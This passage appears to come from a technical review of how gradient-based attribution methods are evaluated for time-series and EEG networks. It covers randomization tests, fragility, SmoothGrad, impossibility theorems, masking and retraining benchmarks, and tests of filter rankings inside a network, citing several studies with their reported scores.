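Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method's explanations are correct. A method that computed the correct gradients but assigned them to the wrong filters would pass, because its output would change with the weights. The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to recognize only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method on these images.

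In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) repeated the weight test on time series, using nine methods and two kinds of convolutional network. The results resembled those for images. Plain gradients and integrated gradients changed with the weights, while guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation often did not.

A similar test could check the band ranking of Borra and colleagues. Normalization gives quiet bands larger derivatives whatever the final layer's weights are. Someone could replace those weights with random numbers, leave the rest of the network unchanged and recompute the ranking. If high gamma still came first, its rank would not reflect how the final layer uses the bands.

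### Small input changes and averaging over noise

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that two nearly identical images with the same prediction can have very different explanations. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), an imperceptible change to an image in the experiment moved the highlighted region to parts that no person would consider relevant. The attack worked against plain gradients, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and even random changes could alter the importance scores. For 1,000 small photographs, the 2017 paper also found that the direction in which the explanation changes fastest is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, which is why an attacker can alter the explanation without changing the prediction.

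For example, a score might equal the larger of two activations, max(a1, a2). If a1 is 1.00 and a2 is 0.99, the gradients with respect to a1 and a2 are 1 and 0. Raising a2 by 0.02 changes them to 0 and 1 but raises the score only from 1.00 to 1.01.

It is debatable whether this counts against gradients. Both sets of gradients in the example are correct, because the score really does switch from one activation to the other. Löffler and colleagues mention the same objection, that an explanation perhaps should not be stable when the network is not. The network of Borra and colleagues is less exposed to the problem because its only nonlinearity before the class scores is the ELU, whose slope changes by at most 0.02 when its input changes by 0.02. Averaging over 72 trials per class also limits the effect of any single trial.

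SmoothGrad is one reply to noisy gradients. It adds random noise to the input N times and averages the maps:

E_sg(x) = (1/N) · Σ_i E(x + g_i),

where E is the original explanation and g_i is the i-th sample of noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reaches both activations in the example, the average gradients are 0.53 and 0.47 before the change and 0.47 and 0.53 after it. The order still reverses, but the values barely move. With signed gradients, the average is the gradient of the average score over the noisy copies, so it describes a smoothed version of the network.

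Noise of this size does not solve the saturation problem. In the capped sum min(1, a1 + a2), with both activations at 1, a1 + a2 would have to fall from 2 to below 1, a drop of seven standard deviations, before any gradient differed from zero. White noise is also awkward for EEG, both here and as a baseline, because an amount that hardly affects the alpha band may overwhelm high gamma.

Löffler and colleagues altered each time series slightly and measured how much the explanation map changed. SmoothGrad and plain gradients had low average robustness, while Grad-CAM and relevance propagation were relatively robust. SmoothGrad's maps also differed a lot between series of the same class. Löffler and colleagues suspect that the added noise compounds, or that the method concentrates on details specific to one series.

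### Two impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, a positive attribution does not in general mean that raising the feature will raise the model's score, though people often read it that way. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions of all features add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its function would get alone.

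The theorem starts from an input x, a feature j, a distance δ, a baseline, and any two behaviours g⁰ and g¹. Each behaviour describes how the output might vary while feature j stays within δ of its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond this interval on both sides, and the baseline has some weight on values just outside it.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain every model that follows g⁰ or g¹ inside the interval and continues as a function with two linear pieces outside it.

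For any complete and linear method, and any rule that chooses between g⁰ and g¹ from the attributions alone, it then holds that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of returning g⁰ over all models that follow g⁰. Its sensitivity (the statistical term, not a derivative) is its lowest probability of returning g¹ over all models that follow g¹. A coin toss achieves ½ for both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

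An example with a single feature a, whose baseline is 0 and current value is 1, shows why. In network A, the score equals a. In network B, the score climbs from 0 to 1.5 at a = 0.75, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at a = 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both networks, because both scores go from 0 to 1. But a small increase in a from its current value raises A's score and lowers B's. The gradients distinguish the two networks, since they are 1 for A and −2 for B.

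The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. It does not cover plain gradients, gradient times activation or Grad-CAM, because they are not complete. DeepLIFT is complete, but the theorem does not cover it either, because it applies only to attributions that depend solely on the function a network computes, and DeepLIFT's results also depend on how the network computes that function. For plain gradients, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient always separates models that react to a feature from models that hardly do.

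The result also applies to filters if one treats the layers after them as the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend it from single features to groups. But the set of possible models must then be rich. In the network of Borra and colleagues, the score can only rise or only fall as a single activation before the ELU increases, so a pair like A and B cannot occur. Deeper networks do not have this guarantee.

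A worst-case guarantee may not describe trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether each explanation method could tell if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output reacted strongly to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

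They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For a bank of 32 filters, multiplying one filter's output at a time by 0.9 or by 1.1 takes 64 runs of the later layers per trial and shows directly whether a stronger rhythm raises the score.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof assumes only that two features can have opposite orders of importance in equally good models, which statisticians call the Rashomon property. Networks with two filters that share an output, as in the previous section, have this property. A stable ranking must give the same order for all of these networks, so it is wrong for some of them. The paper includes a proof verified by the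 Lean proof checker. One alternative is to combine rankings from several trained networks and accept ties between filters that are ordered differently across them.

### Known answers: time steps, variables and frequencies

Researchers who create artificial data know where the classes differ, so they can check whether a map highlights that place. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) did this for four kinds of network, with methods including plain gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad. The series had several variables, only some of which mattered at any given time. The maps tended not to separate important variables from important moments, so a high value for one variable at one moment could mean that the variable mattered or only that the moment did.

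The proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, first scores each time step as a whole, then scores the variables, and multiplies the two scores. A variable that does not matter then gets a low value even at an important time step. Rescaling improved the maps for every method except SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP. Filter sensitivities have three dimensions (filter, electrode and time), so this kind of confusion can arise in even more ways.

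In *Empirical Comparison of Deep Learning Explainability Approaches for EEG Using Simulated Ground Truth*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested twelve backpropagation-based methods on simulated EEG recordings in which they controlled the time, location and frequency of the class difference. DeepLIFT was the most consistent in all three respects, which helps explain why later EEG studies adopted it. Plain saliency maps did badly and were not specific to the class or to the trained model when the researchers randomized labels or weights. This conflicts with the results of Adebayo and colleagues on images and Löffler and colleagues on other time series, and it supports the criticism that the outcome of a randomization test depends on the data.

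In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested explanation methods on simulated series. In some series, the classes differed within a particular stretch of time, and in others they differed in a property of the whole series, such as its frequency or phase. Methods including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME could locate an informative stretch but failed to give useful maps when the classes differed in frequency, phase or another property of the whole series.

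Gradients at filter outputs avoid part of this failure. If one class consists of 9 Hz waves and the other of 20 Hz waves, every time step is equally informative, so a map over time cannot highlight what separates the classes. With one filter for each frequency, the classes differ in which filter responds, and a ranking of the filters can show this. This works only if the filters are narrow enough to separate the frequencies. If the waves are at 9 and 12 Hz, a single alpha filter passes both, and its high rank would not show that the network distinguishes two frequencies within the band.

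Phase differences are harder to interpret. If both classes contain 10 Hz waves of equal power but one class's waves start a quarter of a cycle later, the 10 Hz filter will rank first in a network that solves the task. The ranking would be correct, but a reader would probably conclude that the classes differ in 10 Hz power.

### Masking the highest-ranked points

Real recordings have no known correct explanation, so most benchmarks remove the points a method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) ran the test in reverse. They started with a series of zeros, the mean of their standardized data, and restored the original values in order of rank. The table shows the percentage of points each method needed for 90% of the predictions to match the originals.

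| Method | Pen movements | ECG5000 heartbeats | FordA machine faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 34 | 32 | 88 |
| Gradient times input | 16 | 18 | 69 |
| Integrated gradients | 12 | 11 | 70 |
| Feature ablation | 15 | 6 | 44 |

Plain gradients needed the most points on all three datasets. Mercier and colleagues blame noise, but the test also favours measures of contribution over measures of sensitivity. Restoring a point whose original value was close to zero changes almost nothing, however sensitive the score is to that point. A poor result therefore does not mean that the gradients measure sensitivity incorrectly.

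Grad-CAM did best when Löffler and colleagues masked single points by replacing them with the mean, and comparatively badly when they replaced whole stretches. They also scored how much a map changes between the most and the least likely class. Grad-CAM's maps changed most, while integrated gradients gave similar maps for both classes. The similarity may come from a component that all class scores share, which subtracting one score from another would remove. Across 729 experiments, no method was best on every measure, and the measures were nearly uncorrelated. The dataset affected the results much more than the choice between the two network types did.

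*TIMING* describes a flaw in tests that remove many points at once, which is that opposite effects can cancel. Suppose removing one method's two top-ranked points changes the class probability by +0.3 and −0.3, while removing another method's top two changes it by +0.05 each. If the effects are additive, removing both points changes the probability by 0 for the first method and by 0.1 for the second. The second method looks better although it missed the influential points.

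The proposed measure, cumulative prediction difference, removes the points one at a time and adds up the sizes of the changes:

CPD = Σ_k ‖F(x_k) − F(x_(k+1))‖₁,

where x_k is the series without its k highest-ranked points, F gives the class probabilities, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the classes. Counting a single class, the two methods in the example score 0.6 and 0.1.

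Under this measure, integrated gradients, a method from 2017, scored higher than much newer methods. On intensive-care records labelled by whether the patient died, with 50 points removed, it scored 0.342. Extrmask, which learns a mask, scored 0.204, TimeX++ scored 0.027 and ContraLSP scored 0.013. DeepLIFT scored 0.142. TIMING, a modified version of integrated gradients that leaves some segments of the series unscaled, scored 0.366 but does not preserve completeness. The comparison did not include plain gradients.

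Integrated gradients did better or worse than Extrmask depending only on whether the researchers ranked its scores with their signs or by absolute value. After they removed the top 10% of points from the same records, the share of predictions that stayed the same was 85.5% with the signed ranking and 97.4% with the absolute ranking, compared with 93.0% for Extrmask. A lower share is better.

Cumulative difference also has a weakness, because it rewards any change in the prediction, including erratic changes on series unlike any in training. The paper warns that a method could inflate its score by alternating between positive and negative points. On Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset with known answers, integrated gradients had a higher cumulative difference than Extrmask and ContraLSP but located the planted points less accurately. Its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.43, compared with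 0.98 and 0.75 for Extrmask and 0.97 and 0.85 for ContraLSP.

### Masking scores against known answers

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, studied this disagreement with very simple data. Each series had 150 time steps of noise, with one feature, such as a pulse or a short sine wave, planted at a random position. Both classes had the same feature, but it was either twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. Two standard networks learned these tasks, mostly with at least 90% accuracy.

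Baer and colleagues then scored plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion in two ways. The first score measured how well the high attributions overlapped with the planted feature. The second compared how much the class probability fell after masking the highest-ranked points with how much it fell after masking the lowest-ranked ones. The overlap score was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the masking score was better for class 0 in six. Within single series, the two scores were almost unrelated, with average rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

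The overlap and masking scores differed widely in one case with sine waves of different strength. Plain gradients in one of the networks had an overlap score of 0.22 for the weak class and 0.36 for the strong class, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the masked points with zeros gave masking scores of 0.51 for the weak class and 0.04 for the strong class. A researcher who saw only the masking scores would conclude that the explanations of the strong class were nearly worthless.

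Plain gradients located the planted features at least as well as the other methods. Across all datasets, classes and networks, the published overlap scores average about 0.30 for gradients, 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.22 for occlusion.

Tests with planted features are not fully reliable either, because a network may not use the whole feature. Baer and colleagues suggest that their networks recognized a shift in level by its edges. If so, a correct map would highlight only the edges and get a low score. A network may also recognize the weak class partly by the absence of a strong feature, which has no position for a map to highlight. The same problem arises with a drop in mu power.

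### Retraining on the remaining points

Masking a series, like ablating a filter, gives the network signals unlike those in training. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the classifier's response to such series unreliable for this reason. One solution is to retrain the network on masked series.

In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) used this approach with four kinds of network. They kept only the highest-ranked points in the training and test series, set the rest to zero, retrained the networks and measured their accuracy. They repeated this for increasing shares of points and computed the area under the accuracy curve, which equals the average accuracy over all shares.

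| Method | Sleep stages (EEG) | Machine faults (FordA) | Animal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 62.7% | 73.9% | 67.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 67.2% | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 80.4% | 93.1% | 63.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.2% | 93.7% | 63.7% |
| TimeX++ | 74.1% | 87.9% | 73.2% |
| TimeSliver | 84.0% | 93.9% | 74.3% |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did far better than Grad-CAM on EEG and machine-fault data, but worse than a random order on animal sounds. A method's good result on one kind of signal therefore does not reliably predict its result on another. On three of four artificial datasets with known answers, Grad-CAM matched or beat integrated gradients. Its precision-recall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.64, while TimeSliver scored at least 0.94 on all four.

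The test measures how much information the kept points contain, not what the original network used. The same limitation applies to the test in which Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues removed electrodes before retraining. The mask itself can also contain information about the class. If the explanations for deep sleep keep long stretches and those for wakefulness keep scattered points, a new network can tell the classes apart by the pattern of zeros.

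The EEG results hint that the mask itself may reveal the class. Accuracy fell sharply when the last points were restored and the series were complete. Pandey and colleagues conclude that some segments count against the correct class, but losing a mask that reveals the class would produce the same drop. Replacing all the kept values with ones and retraining would distinguish between the two explanations, because only the pattern of the mask would remain.

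TimeSliver itself is a network that uses a derivative at an intermediate representation. It cuts a series into overlapping segments and describes each in two ways. The numbers Z_ki give the share of segment k that falls into amplitude range i, and the numbers Q_kj are the outputs of learned convolutional filters. The network sums their products over the segments,

P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki·Q_kj,

and a linear layer turns P into class scores. To score a segment, Pandey and colleagues take the derivative of the class score with respect to each P_ij and multiply its absolute value by the segment's share of P_ij, keeping evidence for and against the class apart.

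The shares Z_ki lie between 0 and 1 whatever the amplitude of the signal. When Pandey and colleagues replaced them with a projection of the raw series, the known-answer scores dropped by 17% on average, although the accuracy stayed the same. This result fits the earlier argument that the scale of a signal can distort a ranking without affecting the predictions. It also shows that gradients at a hidden layer can work well when researchers design the network around them, though it does not establish that they work in networks designed for accuracy alone.

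### Realistic replacements

Another way to avoid unnatural masks is to fill the gap with a plausible signal. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains predictions using named regions, such as the P-wave, QRS complex and T-wave of a heartbeat. It removes a region by using a statistical model to generate a replacement that matches the signal's texture and joins smoothly to its surroundings. A region's importance is its average effect on the prediction over many combinations of present and absent regions.

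Each method's score was the rank correlation between the importance it assigned to regions and the change in the model's output when each region was replaced. The scores were computed once with generated replacements and once with a simpler replacement that was not designed to look realistic.

| Method | Artificial, generated | Artificial, simple | ECG, generated | ECG, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
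| GRAIL | 0.87 | −0.18 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.29 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | −0.29 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

On the artificial data, integrated gradients score best of all methods with the simple replacement but worse than useless with the generated one. Menadjiev and colleagues acknowledge that a method scores best when the test removes evidence the same way the method does. This applies to GRAIL too, because it computes its explanations with the same generator that produces the replacements.

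They write that GRAIL also scores best on real recordings with the simple replacement, but their results do not support this. On ECG, GRAIL scores 0.37, below integrated gradients (0.43) and WindowSHAP (0.52), which computes Shapley values for stretches of time. On the machine-fault data, GRAIL scores 0.05 and integrated gradients 0.31. The generator is another reason for doubt, because Menadjiev and colleagues found that its uncertainty estimates are inaccurate, most of all on the data where GRAIL's explanations score best.

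### Tests on signals inside the network

Hardly any of these tests examine sensitivity at a filter's output. *TIMING*, *GRAIL*, and Baer and colleagues scored only explanations of the input. Mercier and colleagues excluded every method that requires choosing an internal layer. Adebayo and colleagues, Löffler and colleagues, and Pandey and colleagues included Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a hidden layer, but they scored its map over the input, not the weights it gives to individual filters.

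For time series, the most direct evidence still comes from two studies that removed filters. Siddiqui and colleagues tested only the most and the least influential filter of each layer. Ellis, Miller and Calhoun removed groups of filters, but to test relevance propagation instead of gradients. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared rankings of many filters in an image network.

Test results for input gradients do not automatically apply to gradients with respect to intermediate signals. An input gradient adds up the effects of all filters, so it can be accurate even when a ranking of the filters is arbitrary, as when two filters share a passband. In a deep network, the early layers may also make the input map saturated or noisy, while gradients with respect to signals a few layers later are neither.

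The network of Borra and colleagues is unusually well suited to such a test. Its final layer is linear and each filter has its own path to it, so every filter's exact contribution to the difference between two class scores is known for each trial, without masking, retraining or simulated data. After subtracting each filter's mean, one could average the absolute contributions over trials and compare the resulting ranking of the 32 filters with their ranking by sensitivity. Repeating the comparison with each sensitivity multiplied by the standard deviation of the filter's output would show how much of any disagreement comes from differences in output scale. The trained networks already exist, and the calculation needs one forward and one backward pass per trial and class.
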